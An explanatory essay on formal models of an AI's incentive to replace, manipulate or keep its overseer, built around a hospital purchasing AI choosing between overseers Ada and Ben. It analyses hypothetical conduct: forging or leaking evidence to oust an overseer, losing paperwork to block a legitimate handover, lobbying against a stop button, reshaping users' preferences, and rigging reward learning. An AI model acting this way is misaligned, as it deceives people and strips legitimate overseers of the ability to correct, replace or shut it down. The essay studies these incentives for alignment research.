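# Formal incentives for an AI to change who its principal is

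## What does it mean for an AI to have an incentive to change its principal?

In economics, a principal is someone who has another party, the agent, act on their behalf, as a client does with a lawyer or a board with a chief executive. Writers on AI safety use the word for the person or group that an AI system is there to serve and obey. In their formal models, they usually treat the principal as fixed and study how well the AI will serve it. But an AI with enough influence may be able to affect who the principal is. It could help one manager win a post over another, or supply the figures that get someone fired. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on its objective, and for several well-known kinds of objective, one can derive the answer mathematically.

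The *principal role* is the position whose holder the AI serves and obeys, and the *occupant* is the person or group holding that position at a given time. For example, a president is the occupant of the presidency. An *overseer* is an occupant in their capacity to approve, correct or shut down the AI.

Suppose an AI does the purchasing for a hospital, which appoints one person at a time to oversee the AI. Ada holds this seat. She sets the AI's targets, approves large orders and can switch it off. The AI can cause the seat to pass to Ben, perhaps by writing an honest memo about his merits, leaking Ada's mistakes or inventing some. The formal setup doesn't depend on the hospital. It includes only a seat, two people and an AI that can replace one with the other.

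The AI's objective might favour Ben for any of three reasons. He may be easier to satisfy, because Ada wants cheap supplies that also meet a long list of ethical conditions, while Ben just wants cheap supplies. He may be less likely to shut the AI down. Or he may be more capable, which favours him if the objective rewards the AI for what its principal can get done. These reasons can conflict, since a more capable Ben might spot more faults and shut the AI down sooner.

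### The decision model

The usual tool here is the Markov decision process, which models something that acts step by step under uncertainty. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. It might cover stock levels, prices and, if the modeller chooses, who oversees the AI. An *action* is something the AI can do in that state. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, based on the current state and action. The *reward* is a number for each step that is higher when things go better by the AI's objective. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state.

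Since the AI cannot be sure what will follow from its actions, it ranks policies by *expected value*: multiply each possible total reward by its probability and add up the results. A one-in-four chance of 100, with nothing otherwise, is worth 25. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 3.5, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

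$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $R$ the reward. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure.

### The incentive as a difference

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that can disable its own off switch. They expressed its incentive to leave the switch alone as one number: the expected value of leaving the decision to the human, minus the expected value of the robot's next best option. One can do the same for a change of principal. The *replacement incentive* is the expected value, by the AI's own objective, of causing a change of occupant minus that of not causing it:

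$$\text{replacement incentive} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{change}}} J(\pi) \; - \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{leave}}} J(\pi).$$

Here $\Pi_{\text{change}}$ contains the policies by which the AI causes the seat to change hands, and $\Pi_{\text{leave}}$ contains the rest.

An example with invented numbers shows how the replacement incentive can change while the two possible principals stay the same. Suppose the AI expects a reward of 6 per step under Ada and 7 under Ben, and that installing Ben reduces its reward by 5, once, at the start. With $\gamma = 0.9$, keeping Ada is worth 60 and installing Ben is worth 70 − 5 = 65, so the incentive is +5. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the values are 12 and 14 − 5 = 9, so the incentive is −3. It crosses zero at $\gamma = 0.8$. If the scheme works only half the time and the AI loses the 5 regardless, the incentive at $\gamma = 0.9$ falls to 0.

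"Not causing it" needs a careful definition, because Ada might leave anyway. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, faced the same difficulty with AI systems that alter what a user wants. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's wishes develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. They concede that it can be hard to say what "doing nothing" means in practice. If we apply the same comparison to the hospital, and Ada would retire after three steps anyway with Ben succeeding her, the AI with $\gamma = 0.9$ gains only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 by pushing her out now, which is less than the 5 it loses by doing so.

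Side effects can also obscure the difference. An AI might expose a fraud to save money, and Ada might lose her seat as a result, even though her departure doesn't affect the AI's reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a stricter notion, the instrumental control incentive, which excludes such cases. Roughly, an AI has this incentive over a variable when its expected reward would change if it could choose its effect on that variable separately from its effects on everything else. If Ben is worth exactly as much to the AI as Ada, the AI has no such incentive over who occupies the seat. Comparing the two courses of action isolates the replacement incentive only if they match in everything except the swap, its cost and its consequences.

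### The human as a player or as part of the state

The calculation also assumes a model in which the role of principal can pass to someone else. A modeller can represent the human as a player, with a fixed identity and her own choices, or as part of the state, which the AI's actions can alter.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, a robot is considering an action whose worth to the human, $U_a$, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If the human lets good actions through and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because her choice carries information about $U_a$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then replace her with a part of the environment that lets the action through with a fixed probability $p$, whatever its worth. Waiting now yields $pU_a$, and the robot can do at least as well by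 either acting or switching itself off, whichever it expects to be better. So the robot's reason to defer depends on the human choosing by her own judgment. But no move in the game replaces her with a different human, so the robot's incentive to do so is undefined, not zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do list a second human among the complications one might add.

At the other extreme, the transition function in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) covers every process in the world, including "the people, their emotions and institutions, apples falling down, the weather". In such a model, Ada may be dismissed between one state and the next, and the AI's actions can make that more or less likely.

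*The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this way of modelling that an agent treats the humans who specify and enforce its goal as a variable to shape, and that if they obstruct that goal, it has a formally derived incentive to modify the process. The general results are more cautious. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram of causes and effects permits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a causal path runs from the AI's decision, through that variable, to its reward. "Permits" means that some choice of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive. The diagram cannot show how strong the incentive is, or whether it favours replacing the overseer or keeping them, which depends on the actual numbers. They mention the overseer's behaviour as a variable of this kind. Applying the test to the overseer's *identity* is a short inference from their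 work.

### What a positive number predicts

A positive replacement incentive is a property of an objective in a model. It predicts what an AI will do only if the AI really optimises that objective, can change its principal, and foresees the effect of doing so.

Holtman's simulations show how much depends on those conditions, although they model a stop button rather than a change of principal. His agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. Each petrol car earns it 2 until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, the public presses the button at the end of step 6. An agent with no power to lobby builds petrol cars until then and switches to electric cars afterwards. An agent with even a little lobbying power diverts some production into delaying the press. At the highest levels of lobbying power Holtman tried,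 the public never presses the button during the run.

Holtman then held the lobbying power fixed and varied only the reward for an electric car after the press. At a reward of 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, at 2 it did not lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. The public and the agent's abilities stayed the same, so the payoffs alone explain the reversal. The agent also had perfect foresight, which no hospital purchasing system has, because Holtman let it predict the future with a copy of the simulator that ran its world.

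The condition about available actions has a precedent in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), which criticises an earlier definition for counting events that an agent cannot feasibly bring about, and so overstating the incentives that shape its policy. An AI might do better by its own objective under Ben than under Ada, but if it has no influence over appointments, Ada has nothing to fear from it.

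### Changing the occupant or changing her mind

The AI could also keep Ada as its principal and change what she wants. Carroll and colleagues represent a person's wishes as a parameter $\theta$, and let the AI's action affect both the next state and the next value of $\theta$. They repeat a warning from earlier work that an AI optimised simply to satisfy users' future preferences will try to make those users easier to satisfy.

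One value of $\theta$ could also stand for Ada's wishes and another for Ben's. The equations would not change, because they don't include whether the two values belong to the same person. An AI that gains when Ada stops caring about ethical sourcing gains in the same way when someone who never cared about it replaces her. Carroll and colleagues do not describe their model in terms of one person replacing another, but they make a similar suggestion, that it could be adapted to a group whose combined preferences change over time.

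Replacing Ada with Ben is not quite the same as changing Ada's wishes. Ben may differ from Ada in his abilities and his readiness to use the off switch, so the transition function may change along with $\theta$. Ada also keeps her earlier wishes after Ben takes over, whereas she no longer holds them if the AI has persuaded her to change them. In both cases, adding $\theta$ to the state doesn't settle which wishes should be used to score the outcome, and that choice can determine whether the incentive is positive or negative.

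Three families of objective supply the rewards in the models that bear on Ada and Ben:

- In an *assistance game*, the AI and a human share one reward function, which only the human knows at the start. The AI has to learn it from what she does, as the robot in the off-switch game learns from whether she presses the switch.
- An *empowerment* objective rewards the AI for how much a person's actions can determine future states, a quantity researchers usually measure in bits. It can do without an account of what the person wants, but it does need to know which person.
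- *Attainable utility* is the expected value that an agent could achieve for a given goal from its present state. Designers use it mainly in penalties, which charge the AI for actions that change how well it could pursue goals other than its assigned one.

### Corrigibility, and towards whom

An AI that accepts correction might avoid the whole problem. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave this property its standard definition. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them, and it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It also preserves their ability to correct it, including when it builds new agents. The paper does not expect agents to be corrigible by default, because an agent that maximises some quantity $U$ will usually achieve more $U$ if it carries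 on maximising $U$, which gives it a reason to resist correction. As with the qualification about available actions, this becomes a problem only when an agent has enough autonomy and intelligence to consider options such as disabling its shutdown button or manipulating the people who might press it.

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the term more broadly, for an AI that also keeps people informed and helps them stay in effective control of their resources. This AI turns off at the press of a button because its overseer wants it to.

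Each definition includes a role for a person or group. Soares and colleagues assign it to "the programmers" and Holtman to "authorized parties". Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, have a human overseer, whose instructions the agent follows without inappropriately influencing them. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose AI systems whose one overriding objective is empowering a "designated human principal" to guide and correct them. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than specifying all of human value. It may be more neutral about values, but it can't be neutral about who the principal is. An AI that only obeys will buy what Ada wants while Ada is its principal and what Ben wants once Ben is, and the more faithfully it obeys, the more the outcome depends on which of them has that role.

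Suppose such an AI gets Ada replaced by Ben. If "the programmers" means particular people, the AI has failed to be corrigible, because Ada can no longer correct it. If the phrase means whoever holds the role, it may not have failed, because Ben has every power that Ada had. Forging evidence against Ada would break the rule on deception under either reading, but sending an honest memo to the hospital board would not obviously break any rule.

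Potham and Harms deal with part of this outside the AI, through certification programmes for principals and audits of how they use their position. They also want to test how an AI handles unclear authority. Their plan compares several ways for the AI to store its understanding of the principal, including text in its prompt and training that changes its weights. The choice could determine whether the AI follows a particular person or whoever holds that person's position. An AI trained to treat one person as its principal might go on deferring to her after she has left, while one that looks up its principal in a prompt might serve whoever can edit the prompt.

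Commenters on Christiano's essay discuss an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. The AI cannot be corrigible by either party, because then the treaty would bind nobody. One commenter imagines making the AI answer to a judiciary, but grants that this raises the same questions about how to construct the judiciary.

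## Whose wishes count after the occupant changes?

If the purchasing AI gets Ben to replace Ada as its principal, Ben may think the result excellent while Ada thinks it dreadful. The rule for whose wishes are used to score the outcome usually determines whether the AI gains by finding someone easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues make the choice of rule explicit. They write $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ for the reward of a step as judged by someone with wishes $\theta$, which lets two sets of wishes score the same step differently. If $\theta_t$ stands for the wishes of whoever holds the seat at step $t$, three of the objectives they compare become rules for scoring a change of principal over $H$ steps:

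- *First-occupant scoring* values everything by the wishes of whoever held the seat at the start: $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Their name for it is "initial reward".
- *Occupant-at-the-time scoring* values each step by the wishes of whoever holds the seat at that step: $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. They call this "real-time reward".
- *Last-occupant scoring* values the whole history by the wishes of whoever holds the seat at the end: $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, or "final reward".

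Developers already use rough versions of all three, often without meaning to. A recommender system that maximises clicks uses occupant-at-the-time scoring, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to last-occupant scoring, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. Learning a model of what someone wants and then training an AI against that frozen model is close to first-occupant scoring. Carroll and colleagues say these matches hold only under simplifying assumptions.

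### A two-period example

Suppose Ada holds the seat in period one, and the AI can arrange for Ben to take over before period two, at a penalty of 0.05. When the AI serves Ada, its purchases satisfy her at 0.60 per period. When it serves Ben, they satisfy him at 0.95 and Ada at only 0.10. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity later rewards are not discounted.

If Ada keeps the seat, the AI scores 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 under every rule. If it installs Ben, the scores diverge:

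| Scoring rule | Period one | Period two | Total after the cost | Replacement incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-occupant | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.65 | −0.55 |
| Occupant-at-the-time | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.50 | +0.30 |
| Last-occupant | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.85 | +0.65 |

In the last row, the AI scores 0.95 in period one even though Ada is still in charge. Under last-occupant scoring only Ben's verdict will matter, so the AI works for Ben rather than Ada from the beginning. That assumes Ada doesn't notice or can't prevent it. If she checked the orders closely enough that the AI could satisfy Ben at only 0.10 in period one, the total would be 0.10 + 0.95 − 0.05 = 1.00, which is 0.20 less than if it kept her. The AI gains from replacing her only if it can satisfy Ben at more than 0.30 in period one.

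Under occupant-at-the-time scoring, the gain from swapping occupants grows with the number of periods left. Each period under Ben instead of Ada adds 0.35, so a swap that itself lowers the score by 0.50 results in a net loss of 0.15 if one period remains and a net gain of 0.20 if two remain. Carroll and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a recommender system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values each step at 10 if the system leaves him alone. He scores the first step of conspiracy content at −100, but once it has converted him, he scores every further step at +100. Over two steps, converting him yields a total of 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30.

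A general theorem also covers models with two sets of wishes, no chance events and no way back from the second set to the first. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it ever could without switching, occupant-at-the-time scoring gives it an incentive to switch, provided it plans far enough ahead. Ben's permanent appointment would fit those conditions. Under last-occupant scoring, converting Bob is worthwhile even over a single step, because the converted Bob also scores the step that converted him.

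First-occupant scoring removes the incentive to replace Ada just because Ben's wishes are easier to satisfy, but it can still favour replacing her for other reasons. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that scores everything by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and so changes his wishes. In the hospital, Ben might be better than Ada at getting what *Ada* wants, perhaps because he negotiates harder. The swap breaks even if the purchases satisfy her at 0.65 with Ben in charge, so if they satisfied her at 0.80, first-occupant scoring would favour the swap by 0.15.

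### Resisting a legitimate handover

Suppose Ada is retiring and the hospital board has properly appointed Ben to succeed her in period two. The AI can keep her in the seat by losing some paperwork, which lowers its score by 0.05. Under first-occupant scoring, letting Ben take over scores 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70, while obstructing him scores 0.60 + 0.60 − 0.05 = 1.15. The AI therefore gains 0.45 by obstructing a decision the board was entitled to make. If Ben took over anyway and a third period remained, the AI would gain a net 0.45 by bringing Ada back, after another 0.05 penalty.

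Carroll and colleagues call the single-person version "reward lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, first-occupant scoring makes it best for the system to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Retraining the system on his current wishes may not help, because by then he may ask for the same thing.

Occupant-at-the-time scoring does better in this example, where accepting Ben is worth 1.55 and blocking him only 1.15, but that is because Ben is easier to satisfy than Ada. If Ben is the incumbent and the board appoints Ada, accepting her is worth 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 and blocking her is worth 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.05 = 1.85. After a purchasing scandal, a board might well appoint someone like Ada because she is more demanding.

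Carroll and colleagues illustrate both problems with a version of Overcooked, a cooking game, in which a robot tries to maximise the reward of a human teammate. The teammate grows fonder of whichever job they do. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who loves carrying onions has more to enjoy than someone who loves delivering soup. Under occupant-at-the-time or last-occupant scoring, the robot has a reason to block the plates until a teammate who loves delivering soup starts carrying onions. Under first-occupant scoring, it has a reason to stop the same person from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding one would help the team, because a single onion would begin to change their tastes.

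Another option is for the AI to plan by the wishes of its present occupant and plan afresh whenever the occupant changes. At each step $t$ it looks $H$ steps ahead and picks the action that begins the plan with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}, s_{t+k+1})\Big].$$

The subscript on $R$ is $\theta_t$ throughout, so the AI judges the whole future by Ada's wishes while she is in the seat, and by Ben's once he replaces her. Unlike an AI with first-occupant scoring, it doesn't try to bring Ada back after she has left. In Parfit's case, it encourages the man until he becomes an unhappy poet, then stops.

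Before the handover, however, this AI can have the same reason to resist as one with first-occupant scoring, depending on why Ada's satisfaction would fall to 0.10. If it would fall because Ben will reject the orders she would have wanted, the AI foresees the loss and gains 0.45 by obstructing him. But suppose Ben would let the AI carry on as before, and Ada's satisfaction would fall only because the AI itself will start working for him. The formula has the AI plan as if it would go on pursuing Ada's wishes, so it expects to satisfy her at 0.60 in period two whoever is in charge, and it does nothing to keep her in charge. That expectation is wrong, and an AI that correctly predicted its change of allegiance would resist in both cases.

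None of these sums account for whether a change of occupant is legitimate. Adding more detail about wishes and rewards may not help, as Carroll and colleagues show with a second example that has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to work out. She objects to the first nudge as strongly as Bob objects to the first conspiracy video, and afterwards she is as glad of the nudge as he is of the video. If we think the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, no rule that uses only the numbers can be right about both. At the hospital, a coup and a retirement could also have identical payoffs.

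### What "easier to satisfy" means

The comparison between Ada's 0.60 and Ben's 0.95 assumes that the two numbers are on a common scale. Decision theory doesn't supply one, because a utility function inferred from a person's choices still fits those choices after we multiply it by a positive number or add a constant. Halving Ben's utilities therefore fits his choices equally well, but makes him worth only 0.475 per period to the AI. Under occupant-at-the-time scoring, installing him then loses 0.175 instead of gaining 0.30. First-occupant scoring avoids this problem because it measures everything on Ada's scale.

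Carroll and colleagues point out that occupant-at-the-time scoring requires adding utilities over time and comparing them between different versions of the same person, and that philosophers and economists dispute whether either is possible. Asking people to report utilities on their own scales encourages them to exaggerate. Bob could protect himself by declaring that conversion is a thousand times worse than he first said, but the converted Bob could then raise his own figures to match, with no natural stopping point. Ada and Ben could inflate their reports in the same way.

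A simple remedy is to rescale each person's utility so that the best achievable result equals 1. Suppose 0.60 is the most any purchasing system could achieve for Ada, and 0.95 the most for Ben. After rescaling, an optimal AI scores 1 in every period, whoever holds the seat. Keeping Ada is worth 2.00 and installing Ben is worth 1.95, because the swap still subtracts 0.05. The AI also gains nothing by blocking the board's choice, at least under occupant-at-the-time scoring. If causing or blocking a change lowers the AI's score at all, it does better to leave the seat alone.

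A real AI falls short of the best achievable result by different amounts for different people. Suppose a perfect purchaser could satisfy both Ada and Ben at 1.00, but this AI manages 0.90 for Ben and only 0.60 for Ada, because it is bad at checking ethical conditions. Rescaling then changes neither score, and installing Ben still gains 0.30. If the best achievable result for Ada is 0.80, her rescaled score is 0.75 and the gain falls to 0.15. The gain disappears only if her best achievable result is about 0.67 or lower. Rescaling therefore removes the advantage of people with modest wishes, but not the advantage of people whose wishes suit the AI's particular abilities. An AI that scores badly with a demanding overseer could improve its purchasing or find a different overseer, and rescaling does not favour the first option over the second.

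The rescaling also has to set the bottom of the scale. If we add 1 to all of Ada's utilities and divide by 2, her best result is still 1 and her choices are unchanged, but her 0.60 becomes 0.80, and the gain from installing Ben falls from 0.30 to 0.10. Setting each person's worst achievable result to 0 would rule out such shifts. The designers would also have to calculate both ends of the scale once, at the start. If the AI recalculated them every period, it could sign an exclusive contract that shut out the ethical suppliers. Ada's best achievable result would then be 0.60, and she would count as perfectly satisfied when she got it.

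### Other candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The other five are meant to limit, in different ways, the AI's influence on the wishes used to score it. The last column of this table is inferred from their definitions.

| Objective | How it works | What it implies for Ada's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Scores each period by the wishes that would have prevailed if the AI had done nothing | Installing Ben for his easier wishes gains nothing, and neither does blocking his proper appointment. The AI may still favour someone who serves those wishes better |
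| Constrained real-time | Uses occupant-at-the-time scoring, but allows only policies that leave people's wishes to develop as they would have without the AI | Rules out both replacement and obstruction, but also an honest fraud report that might cost Ada her job |
| Myopic | Counts only the present step, by present wishes | A swap that pays off next period gains nothing, but the AI can't plan its purchases ahead either |
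| Privileged | Scores everything by one set of wishes that the designers consider correct | If the hospital's charter fills this role, the AI favours whoever serves the charter best |
| ParetoUD | Requires a result at least as good as inaction by every possible set of wishes, then rejects any policy that another such policy improves on for one set without harming the rest | Depends on what counts as inaction |

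Natural shifts looks like the best fit for the hospital because it handles both Ada's wrongful removal and her retirement. But the AI would have to estimate who would be in charge if it had done nothing, which gets harder the longer it has been buying things. The myopic objective is also less safe than it looks, because an action can be rewarded within a single step and still change the user. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as an example.

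Their own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), compares a policy with an AI that does nothing at all. Suppose that without the AI, the hospital's purchases would satisfy Ada at 0.20 a period, or 0.40 in total. Installing Ben would give her 0.65, which is better than inaction, and it could leave Ben better off too. The policy could then pass, since any alternative that is better for Ada may be worse for Ben, and if it did, an objective designed to be cautious would permit the replacement. Installing Ben would fail the test if inaction instead meant buying as usual and leaving the seat alone, because Ada would then score 1.20 under inaction.

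They conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits influence that people might reasonably object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is the only optimal policy in many settings. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) infers from their analysis that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count. When there are two people instead of one, that decision also determines who the AI is working for.

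### Learning processes that an AI can rig

The examples so far assume that the AI knows everyone's wishes. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that has to learn its reward function while already acting to maximise it. In the paper's running example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, and settles which by asking one parent. The child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor", because banking is easier to achieve. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask.

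The paper defines a learning process as a rule that takes the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, $h_n$, and assigns a probability to each possible reward function $R$. It then defines two properties that a good learning process might have.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts. With $\mu$ for a possible environment, $\xi$ for the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in, $\rho$ for the learning process and $\eta$ for the way the environment fixes the reward function, this means

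$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

A process is *unriggable* if, at every point, the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

If the parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, since asking either parent only reveals an existing fact. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker". But it isn't uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask decides the answer. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable.

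By these definitions, an AI with occupant-at-the-time scoring has a riggable process whenever Ada's and Ben's wishes differ and the AI can change the odds of either holding the seat. Under first-occupant scoring, Ada's initial wishes are a fact about the world that the AI can learn but can't change, like the fixed reward parameter in an assistance game. Armstrong and colleagues don't apply their definitions to changes of principal, but the child's choice of parent is very close to such a change.

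Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. As a partial converse, any unriggable process gives the same average reward functions, and so the same optimal behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of possible environments. They say an agent sacrifices reward with certainty when it knowingly does worse by every reward function it might adopt. For example, if asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 beats the 1 available from asking the father. An optimal agent with an unriggable process never does this. Their main result on riggable processes is that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions (one that preserves weighted averages) would make the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty.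 Riggability therefore means that the structure allows this kind of waste, but whether it happens depends on the actual payoffs, so the AI isn't guaranteed to gain by replacing Ada.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides both which side it plays and which side it should want to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the link, so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. The chance that it will want white to win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the link. Giving Ada and Ben equal chances of the seat could allow similar manipulation if the AI could arrange in advance which of them would be in charge during a shortage.

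An experiment tested these ideas by training simple agents in a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father nearby to the west and the mother farther away to the east. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. The experiment treated the mother's answer as correct.

When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking either. Without an answer, it could treat the two careers as equally likely to be correct, so it took the money for a nominal reward of 4.9, but earned −0.1 by the correct reward function. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, it asked the father because he was closer. It expected a reward of 5.2 but would have earned 2.45 on average by the mother's standard. An AI at the hospital might similarly avoid finding out that a strict new overseer had taken over, or take its instructions from whoever was easiest to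 reach.

The proposed remedy is to make the agent learn about something it can't affect. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write on a note and put in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. Forging a note gains it nothing if we instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone *would have* written had we never turned it on. In the grid, agents that used this approach learned what the mother would have said and acted on it, even when they didn't need to ask her.

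For the hospital, the equivalent instruction is to serve whoever would have held the seat if nobody had turned the AI on. This removes the gain from installing Ben because his wishes are easier to satisfy, but it can produce the wrong answer when the AI has legitimately changed events. If the AI reports a fraud and the board dismisses Ada because of it, the AI would keep serving her against the board's wishes, because she would still be in charge if it had never been turned on. A board that can reassign the seat can modify the AI's learning process while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that any learning process people can modify in this way will almost certainly be riggable, so an unriggable one requires its designers to settle a great deal in advance.

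### Averaging present and future wishes

The philosopher Simon Goldstein proposes a compromise in a draft paper on corrigible AI. He builds on Richard Pettigrew's theory of how people should make choices that will change their values. Instead of scoring an outcome by one utility function, the AI takes a weighted average of the utility functions that it will have had in that outcome:

$$U_G(A \,\&\, s) = \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(A \,\&\, s),$$

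where $A$ is the action, $s$ the resulting state, $U_{s,i}$ the utility function that the AI has at time $i$ in that state, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ its weight.

His example is an AI that has made 500 paperclips, values each at 1, and will make 500 more if it keeps this goal. Its operators offer to switch its goal to making staples. It would then make 500 staples, each worth 10 under the new goal. Switching is worth 500 under the present goal and refusing is worth 1,000, so an ordinary maximiser refuses. The averaging AI scores the switch at 500 under its present goal and 5,000 under its future one. With equal weights, the average is 2,750, which is more than the 1,000 for refusing, so it accepts.

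The AI accepts the new goal because it yields more utility for comparable effort. Goldstein calls offering such a goal "sweetening", and says operators must do it for the method to work. He recognises that sweetening also gives the AI a reason to seek sweeter goals on its own initiative, for example by manipulating its operators into giving it 10 points per paperclip.

The method can fail in both directions in the hospital example. Suppose that in any period when the AI serves one person, it satisfies the other at 0.10. If it installs Ben, its best option is to serve him from the start. After the cost, this scores 0.15 by Ada's wishes and 1.85 by Ben's. The average is 1.00, which is less than the 1.20 from keeping Ada, so the AI keeps her. But if we double the scale of Ben's utilities, his score rises to 3.75, the average rises to 1.95, and the AI replaces her. Ben's wishes enter the average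 only if he gets the seat, so an AI that can choose the occupant can also choose whether to count his score, which may be very large.

With Ben's original scale, the AI also resists his legitimate appointment. Accepting it is worth at most (0.20 + 1.90)/2 = 1.05, while obstructing it is worth 1.15. The AI accepts the handover only if it gains enough from satisfying the successor to make up for what it loses by Ada's standards.

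One of Goldstein's two remedies is to give less weight to sweeter goals, so that the AI gains nothing by switching. In the paperclip example, the present goal needs a weight of about 0.89 when a staple is worth 10, and about 0.99 when it is worth 100. This works much like compensating the AI for a change of occupant. The designers have to know how sweet each possible successor is, which again requires a common scale.

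The other remedy is to consider future goals only for actions that take little effort, measured perhaps by how much computation they use. The AI would judge actions that take more effort by its present goal alone. The operators could then make the changes they want easy and other changes hard. Goldstein worries that the AI could still use "low grade manipulation", taking many small, seemingly innocent steps that each make a sweeter goal slightly more likely. He suggests combining the two remedies so that such steps gain too little to be worthwhile. Effort is also a poor measure of legitimacy. Making an honest and thorough case for Ben to the board might take a lot of computation, whereas leaking Ada's mistakes takes one email, about as little effort as acknowledging the board's letter of appointment.

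## Does an assistance game give the AI a reason to replace the human?

Under first-occupant scoring, the AI works for Ada's original wishes even if Ben takes her seat. In an assistance game, the AI also works for Ada's original wishes, but the game doesn't assume that it knows them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition. The AI, which the paper calls the robot, shares the human's reward function but isn't meant to adopt her desires as its own. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to help her get coffee, not to want coffee itself.

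Formally, the game is a tuple

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle,$$

with these parts:

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states, which for the hospital might cover stock levels and prices.
- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
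- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. The actual one, $\theta$, encodes what the human wants, and only she observes it.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward for a step, which is the same number for both players.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter. Both players know these probabilities.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

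The game begins with a random draw of $s_0$ and $\theta$ from $P_0$. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other chose. The human's policy can depend on $\theta$, but the robot's can depend only on the states and actions so far, so the robot has to treat the human's behaviour as evidence about $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the only information used from the past is the robot's current belief about $\theta$. They later built the off-switch game on this template.

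### What the definition leaves out

Two parts of the definition exclude a change of principal. One is that the human is a player. $T$ describes how stock levels and prices change, but it can't turn one player into another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, which made the human part of the environment. They made her a player instead, to capture her incentive to teach the robot. They mention a group of humans with competing objectives only as a possible extension.

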